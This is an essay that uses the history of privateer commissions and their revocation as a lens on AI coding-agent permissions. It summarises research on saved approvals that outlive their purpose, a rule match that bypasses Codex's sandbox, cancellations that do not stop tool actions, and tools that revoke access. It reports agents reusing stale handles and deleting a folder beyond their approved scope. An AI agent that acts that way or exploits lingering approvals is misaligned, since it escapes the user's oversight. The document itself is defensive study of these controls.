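By the early nineteenth century, governments had several ways to restrain a privateer once its commission ended. They could write an end date into the commission, hold a bond against the owners, order the ship home, or refuse in court to recognise its prizes. In 1856 seven governments agreed to stop licensing privateers, though captains who kept raiding after a war were probably a minor reason for the agreement.

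### End dates

French commissions during the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars ran for six, twelve, eighteen or twenty-four months, according to the Musée national de la Marine's *Marines de la Révolution et de l'Empire* (2024). The museum gives these terms for the whole period, so France's general privateering regulation of 22 May 1803 may only have continued them. The shipowner also had to be solvent and leave a security at the office that registered seamen.

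An end date limited how long a forgotten commission could stay in use, but the longer French terms were too long to help much. The Peace of Amiens between France and Britain lasted from March 1802 to May 1803. A captain who received a two-year commission just before the peace could have sailed through all of it with unexpired papers. A six-month term would have been safer, but a captain bound from Brittany to the Indian Ocean could spend much of that time getting there. Captains could also alter the date, as some in the Caribbean had done by changing three months to three years.

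According to Mystic Seaport's *Letter of Marque / Privateer Commission*, American commissions in the War of 1812, like the *Prince Neufchatel*'s, had no end date and stayed valid until the government recalled them or the holder broke the terms of his bond.

### Recall and the ship's journal

A recall order was unlikely to reach a ship in mid-ocean, so the American system relied on checks in port. A U.S. law of 26 June 1812 required every captain to keep a daily journal of when and where he took each prize, what he thought it was worth and which other ships he met. In port he had to show his commission to the customs collector, hand over the journal and swear that it was true. The ship could not sail again until the collector had the journal and had certified that the ship's crew and guns matched the commission.

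The journal was partly for gathering intelligence about enemy fleets, but it also helped police the end of a war. Under the Treaty of Ghent, who owned a prize depended on where and when the captor took it, and the journal recorded both. A captain could falsify the entry, but his crew would know. The fine for a fraudulent journal was $1,000, and half of it, more than a year's wages for an able seaman, went to the informer.

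None of this affected a captain who stayed away from American ports, consuls and warships. France had found it much easier to hold privateers in port than to call them back. From June 1793 to August 1795 it kept privateers in port at home so that their crews could man the navy, but the embargo did not apply in the colonies, which had many privateers.

### What a bond could deter

The American bond was $5,000, or $10,000 for a ship with more than 150 men. The signers promised to pay for damage the ship did "during her commission", so a guarantor could have argued that he owed nothing for a raid after the commission ended. That argument would probably have failed, because the signers also promised to obey American treaties, which would include a peace treaty, and to return a revoked commission.

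The size of the bond was a bigger problem. Suppose a war has ended and a shipowner is deciding whether to let his captain take one more ship. He thinks there is a 30% chance, a figure invented for illustration, that the authorities will catch them. If they do, he loses the prize and the $5,000 bond. Otherwise he keeps the prize.

If a privateer has posted a $5,000 bond and has a 30% chance of being caught, his expected loss on the bond is $1,500. His expected gain is 70% of the prize's value to him, so the bond does not deter him from taking a prize worth more than about $2,140. In general, if *p* is the chance of being caught and *B* is the bond, the bond stops deterring him once the prize is worth more than *pB*/(1 − *p*).

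A single prize could be worth tens of thousands of dollars. In August 1812 the Baltimore privateer *Comet* captured the *Hopewell*, a British ship loaded with sugar, molasses, cotton, coffee and cocoa (Tabarrok, *The rise, fall and rise again of privateers*). *Privateers! Their History and Future* (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, 2015) reports that the *Comet*'s captain, Thomas Boyle, received $1,686.24 for his sixteen shares. The crew's half of the prize was divided into 270 shares, so it came to about $28,500, and the owners would have received about the same.

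The owner could also lose his ship, because a court could sell it to pay damages. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh estimate that fitting out a privateer typically cost about $25,000, and they consider the risk of losing that investment a real deterrent. The table compares these penalties. Its middle column uses the invented 30% chance, and its last column uses the owners' share of the *Hopewell*.

| What the owner loses if caught, besides the prize | Prize value above which he is not deterred, at a 30% chance | Chance of being caught needed to deter a prize worth $28,500 to him |
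|---|---|---|
| $5,000 bond | $2,140 | 85% |
| $10,000 bond | $4,290 | 74% |
| $5,000 bond and $25,000 ship | $12,860 | 49% |

The risk of losing the ship was therefore a much better deterrent than the risk of losing the bond, provided a court could seize the ship. The calculation leaves out the fear of hanging, which mattered more to the captain than to an owner ashore. It also leaves out the guarantors, who risked their own money and so had reason to vouch only for people they trusted.

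A bond had two further weaknesses. It was a fixed sum, so a captain who had already done enough to forfeit it lost nothing more by taking more ships. Ordinary sailors also did not sign it, though they profited from captures too. An able seaman on the *Comet* earned $210.78 from the *Hopewell*, about seven months' wages. If a crew seized its own ship to go raiding, the owners were liable for the bond and the crew was not.

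The bonds of captains who went too far were small compared with what they took. Jennings's bond was worth about an eighteenth of the Spanish silver he and Wills carried off, and the bond Danels lost in Buenos Aires was worth a thirtieth of the coin he took from the *Gran Para*.

### Selling a prize without a court

Prize courts would not give a captain title to a captured ship unless he had a valid commission. American judges were fairly strict even with captains who had one. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh note that a court rejected the first two American prizes of the War of 1812 because the captains of the captured ships had not had a chance to learn that the war had begun.

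But a captor could still sell illegally. Taxes, duties and auctioneers typically took half the value of a prize sold lawfully, so the court's refusal cost him money only if an illegal buyer paid less than half the market price.

The buyer of a captured ship probably risked losing it, because its former owner could recognise and reclaim it. Sugar and indigo were harder to trace, and silver coins were almost impossible to trace. This helps to explain why Coxon's group could sell stolen indigo in Port Royal, and why some of Artigas's captains burned the ships they took and kept the cargoes.

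Captors could also make money by ransoming a ship on the spot. The captured captain signed a promise that his owners would pay later, and the privateer often kept him or another officer as a hostage. Boyle took at least four such ransoms, of $5,000 each. Britain made these promises unenforceable in its own courts in 1782, but British merchants kept paying because courts in other countries would still enforce them. A privateer whose commission had lapsed could take a hostage just as easily, but he would have had trouble suing for the money.

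### Did bonds and courts keep privateers within bounds?

Tabarrok and Nowrasteh think the rules were "surprisingly well-honed" and channelled private greed into a cheap and effective form of war. Mises Wire similarly claims that abuses steadily diminished as privateers became bonded and maritime courts enforced the law more consistently. Both pieces come from writers sympathetic to private enterprise, and Tabarrok and Nowrasteh also want governments to consider bonds for today's military contractors. These views don't make their claims wrong, and privateers did bring many prizes to court, which they would hardly have done if they had been indifferent to the law.

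However, most of the evidence in Tabarrok and Nowrasteh's paper concerns privateering during the War of 1812, not after it. The owners of the *Comet* made an estimated $220,000 from that war. An owner who broke the rules in 1813 risked losing the rest of this income, which was far more than his bond. Once peace came, he could take no more lawful prizes, so he lost his strongest reason to behave well just when his commission ended.

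Crawford, a historian at the U.S. Naval History and Heritage Command, describes a rapid increase in privateering and piracy over the next few years, during the Latin American wars of independence, with American citizens taking part illegally despite the American controls. Many of them sailed from Baltimore, the *Comet*'s home port. In 1820 a committee of the city's residents asked Congress to stop Americans from taking part and to limit the ports that Latin American privateers could enter.

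American courts took prizes away from some of these captains, including Danels. But a captain with a commission from Artigas or Buenos Aires did not need one from Washington, so the President had nothing to revoke. Baltimore's customs collector may also have been an investor.

The economists' argument probably holds for most privateers during a war, when captains wanted to bring their prizes home and then capture more. It is much weaker for captains whose commissions had ended. Nobody has a reliable count of how many of these captains kept raiding, so it is hard to say whether they were a small minority or whether the records show only some of them.

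### The Declaration of Paris

Some governments had tried to give up privateering much earlier. The United States and Prussia promised in a 1785 treaty not to use privateers against each other, but the Americans told their envoy to drop the promise when the treaty came up for renewal in 1797. Their navy was small, and they considered privateers their main weapon against a maritime enemy.

In 1854, while fighting Russia in the Crimean War, Britain and France announced that they would not commission privateers. After the war they made the policy permanent in a declaration on maritime law, signed on 16 April 1856. The UK Parliament's *Declaration respecting Maritime Law* lists the signatories as Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and Turkey.

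The ICRC's copy of the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* has four short articles. The first reads, in full, "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The second protects enemy goods on neutral ships, and the third protects neutral goods on enemy ships. Neither protects contraband, meaning war supplies. The fourth requires a navy that declares a blockade to have enough ships there to enforce it. A government had to accept all four articles or none, and the declaration bound only the powers that joined, in their dealings with each other. According to Crawford, forty-five more eventually joined.

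The United States did not sign the 1856 Declaration of Paris. President Franklin Pierce had explained why in 1854. The country had many merchant ships and few warships, so if both sides in a war gave up privateers, the side with the larger navy would capture far more. His Secretary of State, William Marcy, added that large permanent navies were expensive and a danger to civil liberty. Marcy offered to sign if the other powers would also forbid their navies to seize private property at sea, except for contraband. France, Prussia and other countries liked the idea, but Britain resisted it, and the next president, James Buchanan, suspended the talks in 1857.

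In 1861 the Lincoln administration offered to sign the Declaration of Paris without Marcy's amendment. It hoped the other signatories would then treat the Confederate states as part of the Union and help stop them from using privateers. Britain replied that its agreement would have no bearing on America's "internal differences", and the United States withdrew the offer.

The United States nevertheless announced that it would respect the declaration's principles during the Civil War and again during the war with Spain in 1898, according to lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856*. In 1961 it joined a United Nations convention that defines a warship as a ship belonging to a state's naval forces. Crawford regards this as an implicit renunciation of privateering, although the U.S. Constitution still gives Congress the power to issue letters of marque.

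### Why they abolished it

Pierce's argument suggests British self-interest. Britain had the strongest navy and a huge merchant fleet to protect, and it had suffered badly from privateers before. *Les corsaires et la guerre maritime*, a French book that glorifies privateers, credits the French ones with taking 4,200 English merchant ships in a single war at the end of the seventeenth century. Even if that figure is greatly exaggerated, Britain had good reason to want privateering abolished.

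But in the deal Britain also gave up its long-standing practice of seizing enemy goods from neutral ships, and some British politicians thought this too great a concession. According to a report of an 1875 debate, published by the U.S. State Department, the general feeling in the House of Commons in 1866 and 1867 favoured withdrawing from the declaration.

Neutral trade explains the timing of abolition better. In 1854 Britain wanted to avoid antagonising Sweden and Denmark, whose attitude could affect its operations in the Baltic. It also worried that Russia might use American ports and sailors for privateers. It hoped that promising not to send privateers to search American ships would persuade the United States to refuse the Russians. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation* also mentions the fear of driving a neutral country into an alliance with Russia. The preamble to the Declaration of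 Paris cites uncertain rules that caused disputes between neutrals and countries at war.

Tabarrok and Nowrasteh emphasise slower changes. Governments had become better at collecting taxes and could afford permanent navies, while merchant ships had become harder to convert into warships. Privateers also competed with the Royal Navy for experienced sailors, partly because their crews were exempt from forced naval service. Privateer owners' interests often differed from the state's. A ransomed merchant ship could carry cargo for the enemy again, so Congress banned ransoms in 1813 and offered privateers half the value of any armed British ship they destroyed. These changes explain why the naval powers could manage without privateers by 1856, but not why they all renounced them that year.

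Opponents of privateering had long feared what privateers would do after a war. Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1782 that privateersmen turned to robbery when peace ended their work. In the winter of 1819–20, Congress considered four petitions from peace societies to abolish privateering. One, from Massachusetts, warned that men who had plundered with the law's approval "may continue to plunder in defiance of their prohibitions". In 1823 John Quincy Adams, then Secretary of State, proposed that Britain, France and Russia join the United States in ending both privateering and the naval capture of merchant ships. He expected Britain to be interested because Latin American privateers were harming its trade. France and Russia were sympathetic but would not act without Britain, and the talks with Britain failed, mostly over other matters.

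Continued raiding was therefore part of the American case against privateering, especially around 1820, when it was happening. It seems to have had little influence in Paris a generation later. The declaration's preamble does not mention piracy or raids after a peace, and the negotiators were preoccupied with neutrals. Memories of the raids probably made privateering easier to condemn, but the naval powers had enough other reasons to give it up.

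Abolition still dealt with the problem more thoroughly than bonds or end dates had, since a government that issued no commissions had none to recall. The ban did not stop navies from attacking merchant ships, so it would not have applied to Waddell nine years later even if the Confederacy had accepted it.

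## Coding agents that keep old approvals

AI agents can do very little without permission to use somebody's files and accounts, so abolishing those permissions isn't realistic. Their makers have to rely on the older method of limiting what a permission covers and when it ends. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, show how these limits work in practice.

A coding agent usually asks before it runs a command that could change something. If the user chooses an option such as "always allow," the agent's software saves the approval as a rule.

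### How a "yes" becomes a rule

Suppose Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, proposes running `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who may read and edit one file, and the user approves it permanently. Gemini CLI saves a rule to disk that allows later commands beginning with `chmod`, and then runs those commands without asking. The user agreed to change access to one note, but the rule would also let the agent open a folder of passwords to everyone on the machine.

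Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, traced this process through the source code of Gemini CLI and seven other coding agents. They started where each program decides whether to ask for approval and worked back to the user's decision that had created the rule, noting which details the program kept along the way. To check their reading, they saved an approval in the ordinary way, changed one detail of the action at a time and watched whether the agent asked again. Seven of the eight releases they examined came out between June and September 2026, and Aider's was a year older.

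Four of the agents turn a single approval into a rule that allows later actions. Goose keeps only the name of the tool, so approving one command in its "shell" tool approves every later command in that tool. Gemini CLI keeps the first word of the command. OpenAI's Codex keeps the opening words, for example `python3 runner.py`, and OpenCode keeps the exact command.

Of the other four, Cline and Continue rely on settings that cover a whole type of action or a whole tool, OpenHands keeps an approval only within the same conversation, and Aider saves refusals.

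### How much one approval opens up

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how quickly ordinary work builds up permission. They took the actions that an agent with no saved approvals would have to ask about. They then gave the agent a number of harmless tasks, *h*, let it save the approvals it collected, and calculated what share of those actions would now pass without a question. They call this share conditional history exposure:

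CHE(*h*) = Pr[allowed after *h* tasks | not allowed in a fresh state]

At 0, the agent still asks about everything it would have asked about at the start, and at 1, it no longer asks about any of it. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs for testing agents. The test used actions that were not in the history that had produced the approvals.

| Agent | What a saved approval keeps | Where it still applies | Share passing silently after 64 tasks |
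|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Name of the tool | Later sessions | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI | First word of the command | Later sessions | 0.84 |
| Codex | Opening words of the command | Later sessions, in any project | 0.12 |
| OpenCode | Exact command | Later sessions in the same project | 0.11 |

Goose reached 1.00 after one task, probably because nearly everything in these jobs goes through the shell tool. Gemini CLI went from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two, and then rose more slowly.

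These figures describe a user who lets the agent save approvals. Someone who always answered "just this once" would have a share of zero with any of the four. The measure also counts harmless and dangerous actions alike, so a high share could consist mostly of harmless commands, and a low share could still include a dangerous one.

Codex and OpenCode had almost the same figures, although Codex's rules are looser. The benchmark's tasks vary a lot, so exact commands and long command openings may rarely repeat. A developer who runs the same few commands in one project all month would probably see higher figures for both agents.

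Codex's low figure is also a poor measure of how widely its rules apply. Codex saves them in a file that covers the user's whole installation, not just one project. If a user permanently approves commands beginning with `python3` while working on one project, the approval also covers later projects, including any downloaded from a stranger. The rule doesn't record the task, the project or the reason for the approval.

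When a saved rule matches a command, Codex can also run that command in a different mode. It normally uses a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can touch. Zhang and colleagues tried the same harmless file write in both modes. The sandbox blocked it, but the mode Codex selects after a match allowed it. They tested the rule and the file write separately, not in one continuous session in the ordinary interface, and told the vendor before publishing.

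Even the *Prince Neufchatel*'s open-ended commission named the captain and the enemy. A Goose rule names only a tool.

Even a rule that matches one exact command can cover more than the user meant. If a user approves a command that runs a script and someone later rewrites the script, the still approved command will do something else. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, retained approvals made attacks on agents succeed more often, and narrower rules reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

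Few agent designs have a proper way to end a permission. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 dealt with what an agent is authorised to do. It found many ways to grant and check a permission, but almost none to revoke it while the agent is running or let it lapse with age. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, defines no way to revoke a permission and leaves consent to each application.

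### Closing a file when the tests pass

A permission can be set to end when software observes a particular event. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and ends permissions this way for parts of a task.

In his main example, a programmer wants an optional timeout added to `src/api.py` and carried through to `src/serialization.py`. A task contract, written before the work starts, gives the agent the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. It makes the second file available on request and forbids an unrelated file of packaging notes.

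The agent starts on the first file and then requests the second. PORTICO checks the contract and issues handles, which are temporary references to the file. Each handle works only for this task, this file and one kind of action, such as reading. The agent reads and edits the file through these handles. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels them and removes them from the list of what the agent can use. The agent may still have the file's name in its conversation, but a request that uses an old handle fails. PORTICO denies any request for the packaging notes, both during the task and after it.

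PORTICO closes access only on evidence from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO launched or a decision by a logged-in person. If the agent writes that it has finished, access stays open. Once a file is closed, the agent can't reopen it by explaining why it needs the file.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never revoked it. With both versions, the agent finished the task and stayed within the contract in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read the file again after the reason for opening it had gone, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the version without revocation allowed all ten.

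That split was almost guaranteed, because the second version had no way to block the agent. The more informative result is that the agent finished all ten runs despite the revocation. In six further cases, the agent tried to use an old handle to change a file. PORTICO blocked every attempt, while the other version allowed them all. Another six cases, covering file writes, version-control changes and network connections, had the same result.

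The samples are small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of the same task as checks on reproducibility, not as independent evidence. Most runs used one fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. The experiments set up the misuse on purpose, so they can't measure how often an agent misuses leftover access in ordinary work. The agent finished all 14 tasks set in real software projects without a forbidden action, even when it had unrestricted access.

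In 42 further runs on real projects, however, the agent finished 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. About a quarter of the tasks went unfinished with PORTICO because some contracts closed access too early, some gave no trusted way to reopen it, and sometimes the agent didn't ask for a new grant. That is a large share, although a programmer will notice an unfinished task much sooner than a permission that stays open.

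PORTICO's guarantees also hold only if every action passes through it, including any command that reaches the disk or the network, and if its catalogue of tools correctly describes which files and effects each action involves. It enforces the contract as written, so a contract that grants too much gives the agent too much access. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write, which could easily determine whether anyone uses them. Closing a file blocks only later requests and does not stop a command that is already running.

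### Permission for one stated task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system meant to leave no permissions to revoke. OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may use your account, grants broad scopes such as "make transfers". PAuth instead treats the user's statement of the task as the permission.

Suppose a user writes that if the balance on their Citi credit card is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. Under OAuth, Chase could only ask whether the agent may make transfers. PAuth works as follows:

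1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then works out from this program which transfer Chase should expect, namely a quarter of the Citi balance, paid to the Citi card, and only if the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies that it is $1,200 and signs the figure.
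4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 to the Citi card. Chase checks Citi's signature, does the sum itself and makes the payment.

If the agent had requested $301 or a payment to someone else, Chase would have stopped and asked the user about that exact transfer. Once the agent has finished the task, it has no general permission to make transfers next month.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, shopping, travel, office work and messaging. When the wording was complete, all 100 went through without further questions to the user. PAuth also caught all 634 calls that departed from the task, for example by changing an amount. With the tasks' original wording, 29 of the 100 needed further approval, often because the user had omitted a detail, such as the time of a reminder to book a table.

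"Caught" here means that the service asked the user rather than refusing outright. PAuth's protection therefore still depends on somebody reading the question, although there should be far fewer to read. It also assumes that users carefully check the text of every task, that the wording is clear and that the language model translates it correctly. Each service involved sees the task, which some users may not want.

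The claim that no permission survives the task also depends on the service itself keeping sessions apart. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise an agent could repeat an authorised call from a different session.

PAuth's main drawback is that repeated work needs a new approval each time, even if this week's task is identical to last week's. Zhang and colleagues, who tested PAuth's rule of limiting permission to one task, note that the rule gives up the reuse that saved approvals are meant to provide. Approving the task again is a small burden when the user is at the keyboard, because they have to state the task anyway. It is a much more serious problem for a job like the small business's Monday mailbox check, which runs when nobody is there to approve it. PAuth also has its language model write repeated work as a fixed number of steps, so "every Monday until the accounts are filed"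 would probably be difficult to express.

Sharma and colleagues expect agents to adapt by planning further ahead and requesting approval for more work at a time. Of their 100 tasks, 26 already involved at least five tool calls. Longer requests would mean fewer approvals but would be harder to check, and PAuth relies on users checking them.

### When the agent or its work changes

PORTICO and PAuth end permission when a piece of work ends. A long-running agent can also change while it still has permission. It may save new instructions to its memory, switch to a different model, gain a tool or hand part of the job to another agent.

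Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that a user should fix two limits when granting a permission. One is a list of the kinds of change that the permission may survive. If any other kind of change occurs, the permission is suspended until the user renews it, even if the agent's next action looks harmless. The other is a ceiling, *B*, on everything the agent may do under the permission. At any time *t*, the active permission is whatever the system proposes, cut back to fit under the ceiling:

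*P*(*t*) = *P*proposed(*t*) ∩ *B*

The active permission can shrink at any time, but it can grow only if the agent meets conditions set in advance, and never past *B*. An agent with a good record might be given more of the access the user had already agreed to, but it could not use that record to raise *B*, partly because an agent often produces the test results and work history that make up its own record.

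In Zhang and Zhang's most useful example, a coding agent edits and tests software on one computer, then starts publishing it to a shared repository. The agent's model, memory and tools stay the same, but a mistake now affects other people. A system that checked only for new tools would miss this change. Peace likewise left a privateer's ship and commission unchanged.

The other triggers Zhang and Zhang list are less clear-cut. A new item in the agent's memory may be a harmless fact or an instruction that will steer its later actions. Cancelling every permission after any change would catch the bad cases, but it would also interrupt a lot of ordinary work. They prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every action and never underestimates the effects. They have not measured how often real permissions go stale in this way, or how often their rules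 would interrupt a user unnecessarily. Choosing the ceiling is also hard, because it must be low enough to give meaningful protection without interfering with the agent's work.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that a tool can change while its name stays the same. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside company, an old approval for it no longer means what the user thought. They suggest reusing an approval while its conditions hold, and grouping related steps so that the user can approve or reject them together. Zhang and colleagues similarly want the agent's software to record the facts an approval was based on, check them again before reusing it, and show the user what has changed. They leave open which facts the software should record.

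### Approval fatigue and the case for reuse

All of these designs would sometimes prompt the user again, which adds to the approval fatigue that Surapani and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI agent users about their habits. Only three read the prompts carefully, and thirteen used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the approval process had contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's software had approved actions automatically. Some of these users had turned off all approval questions because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

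People who review code written by agents seem to relax in a similar way. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 65% of the reviewers whose approval rate shifted by at least five percentage points became more likely to approve. Their comments suggested that they were also checking less, which fits habit better than well-founded trust, though some may simply have learned that the agent did good work.

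Users get tired of approval prompts, which is a reason to let agents reuse approvals but also a reason to distrust the saved ones. A user who clicks "always allow" just to dismiss a prompt gives little indication of what they will want next month. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, and want software to distinguish what an agent is technically permitted to do from what the user meant it to do.

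The best direct comparison of standing rules with fresh approval gives little support to either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

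The standing rules cut questions from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did. The rules themselves caused only a little of this difference. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

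Those 148 were about 60% of the overreaching actions the group faced. This implies that the people who approved every action separately still let through roughly 40%. Fresh consent is better than that group's mixture of rules and questions, but it is an unreliable safeguard. Yan's experiment covered a single day, so it could not test what happens when a rule stays in force after its purpose has ended.

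Li and colleagues' system, ConLeash, is a compromise between requiring approval every time and allowing a tool forever. When an agent tries to search for a price list, the user can allow searches in just the current file or anywhere in its parent folder, and ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent tries to search elsewhere. The 16 participants chose a lasting approval in 46% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13% with ordinary "Always Allow" buttons. The saved approvals let 42% of the agent's actions go ahead without a prompt.

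Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and counted 291 times when the agents went beyond what the user had approved. In one case, an agent with permission to work in one project deleted a folder in another. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291, while an ordinary "Always Allow" caught none because it never checked again after the first approval. But the count uses the same definition of a boundary that ConLeash enforces, which probably inflates ConLeash's result.

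However, ConLeash limits approvals by place and type of action, not by time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't express a rule such as "allow for today". If a user approves searches in a client's folder, the approval therefore still applies after the work for that client is finished. ConLeash's permissions are better defined than Goose's, but they can still become residual authority.

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts without saving any approvals. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs to go outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this reduced permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. A sandbox works only if someone has set its boundary correctly, and it is less useful for tasks such as sending email, which are meant to affect something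 outside it.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to say yes with every prompt, and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. The warning is sensible, but the study didn't measure real users, and its ranking of the different approaches changed with the assumed rate of fatigue.

The evidence therefore supports Tomašev and colleagues' idea of standing permissions for routine, reversible work, as long as each one covers only one project and particular files or commands. Agents should ask again before publishing, paying or deleting, and users are more likely to read those requests if they haven't already answered many others that day.

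Adding an end date to these permissions would create little extra work for developers. Suppose a developer has thirty saved rules, a number invented for illustration, and each expires after a month. If the developer still needed all thirty, they would have to answer roughly one and a half extra questions per working day. Rules for finished work would lapse without adding questions, because the agent would no longer need them. The developer would have to renew only the rules still in use, and might well renew those without reading them.

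An end date doesn't require a contract like PORTICO's or any judgement about whether a task is complete. It is a crude limit, since a rule can allow a lot of damage in a month, and it would not affect any access token that the agent's software had left with an outside service. But it would remove old approvals that the user has forgotten.

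## Stop orders and agent work already under way

Ending a permission prevents new actions, but it may not stop one that has already begun. Suppose the small business owner tells the agent to email the invoice summary to the accountant, notices a wrong figure and clicks "cancel" while the message is going out. The screen shows "cancelled", but the accountant receives the summary a few seconds later.

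"Cancelled" might mean that the software has only received the request, that it has stopped waiting for the mail tool, or that the agent's program has shut down. Even then, the mail service may already have the message and be about to deliver it.

### Cancelled runs in six agent frameworks

Developers usually build an agent on a framework, a software library that calls the model, runs the tools and provides controls such as a cancel function. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. The tests were very small programs with no AI model, because a cancel function should work whatever the model is doing.

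In the cancellation test, the program that had started the run (the caller) cancelled the run while a tool was partway through a job. The tool only added a line to a log. The framework failed if that line appeared after the caller had learned that the run was cancelled. The timeout test was the same, except that a deadline passed instead of the caller cancelling. Khan set these rules before running the tests and got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

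| Framework | Cancelled during a blocking tool | Cancelled during an interruptible tool | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late action | Stopped | Late action |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late action | No result | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late action | Stopped | Late action |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late action | Stopped | Stopped, or time limit refused in advance |
| CrewAI | Late action | No result | Action finished before the caller heard of the timeout |
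| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Late action | Late action |

Every framework let at least one action through after reporting a cancellation, mainly because a framework can't stop a blocking tool, which runs separately until it is done. The framework can only stop waiting for the tool, and it then reports the run as cancelled while the tool keeps running. An interruptible tool regularly returns control to the framework, which can then stop it.

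LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, failed to stop even code that the Python version could stop. JavaScript cannot interrupt this kind of job from outside, so the framework acknowledged the cancellation but the action still happened. A developer who moves a working agent from Python to JavaScript could therefore lose reliable cancellation without changing what the agent does.

The frameworks differed more on timeouts. The OpenAI Agents SDK probably had the most sensible approach. It didn't allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, so the developer found out while building the agent that the limit would not work. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the work was finished. This avoided reporting that an action had stopped when it hadn't, but the deadline didn't limit how long the work ran. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a whole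 run, so Khan tested the usual workaround, a deadline set in the surrounding program.

Khan also tried Temporal, a system for running long jobs that have to survive crashes. Temporal passes a cancellation to a running job only when the job sends a heartbeat, a periodic signal that it is still working. A job that sent heartbeats stopped without acting, but the same job without them completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal's documentation explains this, so developers who read it can write tools that send heartbeats often. A recall order likewise reached a privateer only if he called at a port.

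These tests show that late actions can happen but don't measure how often. Khan ranks them as less serious than the faults in the frameworks' approval controls, where one action could go ahead while the user was still deciding about another. A cancellation failure usually lets through only the action in progress. But that action can be a large payment, and a user who is wrongly told that it timed out may well send it again.

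### Thirteen reports from users

Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers for the same kinds of failure and confirmed 13 reports from other people. Six describe work that ran again when an agent resumed after a pause, and five describe problems with several approvals at once.

Only two of them concern cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph program did not stop when it received the cancellation. In the other, a LlamaIndex job ran to completion after its run had timed out or the user had cancelled it. Khan's own timeout test of LlamaIndex did not show this problem, so it may depend on the version or on how the developer wrote the job.

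Thirteen is a minimum. Most of the reports come from LangGraph, which has the largest public tracker. Users also have to notice a late action before they can report it, and they have little reason to check after reading "cancelled".

### Checking each action at the last moment

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each action immediately before it takes effect. When a user cancels a run, SoundGate records the cancellation and refuses everything the run submits from then on. A tool that is still running can keep computing, but it can't send the email. In Khan's tests, SoundGate stopped the late actions in all six frameworks.

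SoundGate also seems to interfere little with legitimate work. In 20 simulated customer-service sessions, it allowed all 20 changes the agent was supposed to make, and each check typically took about a thousandth of a second.

SoundGate can stop only the actions that go through it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool can still act after a cancellation unless the operating system blocks its other routes to the outside world. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has already released, such as a payment request on its way to the bank. If SoundGate is down, the connected tools have to wait, which is reasonable for payments but annoying for routine work.

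### A reservation completed after shutdown

Agents often hand work to other companies' services, where a gate on the user's side may have no control over the later steps. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which every ordinary sign suggests that an agent has stopped, although its work can still take effect. They describe it in general terms, but a hotel booking shows how it could happen:

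1. An office manager asks an agent to book a hotel room. The agent uses its access token to reserve one, and the hotel holds the room without charging for it.
2. The agent puts a message in a queue, a list of jobs waiting for another program. The message asks a booking program, which several departments share, to confirm the room.
3. The manager changes her mind. The system that controls the agent cancels the task and receives a reply that the cancellation succeeded. It revokes the agent's token and checks that the agent's own program is no longer running.
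4. The booking program reaches the message in the queue and confirms the room. The hotel charges the manager's company.

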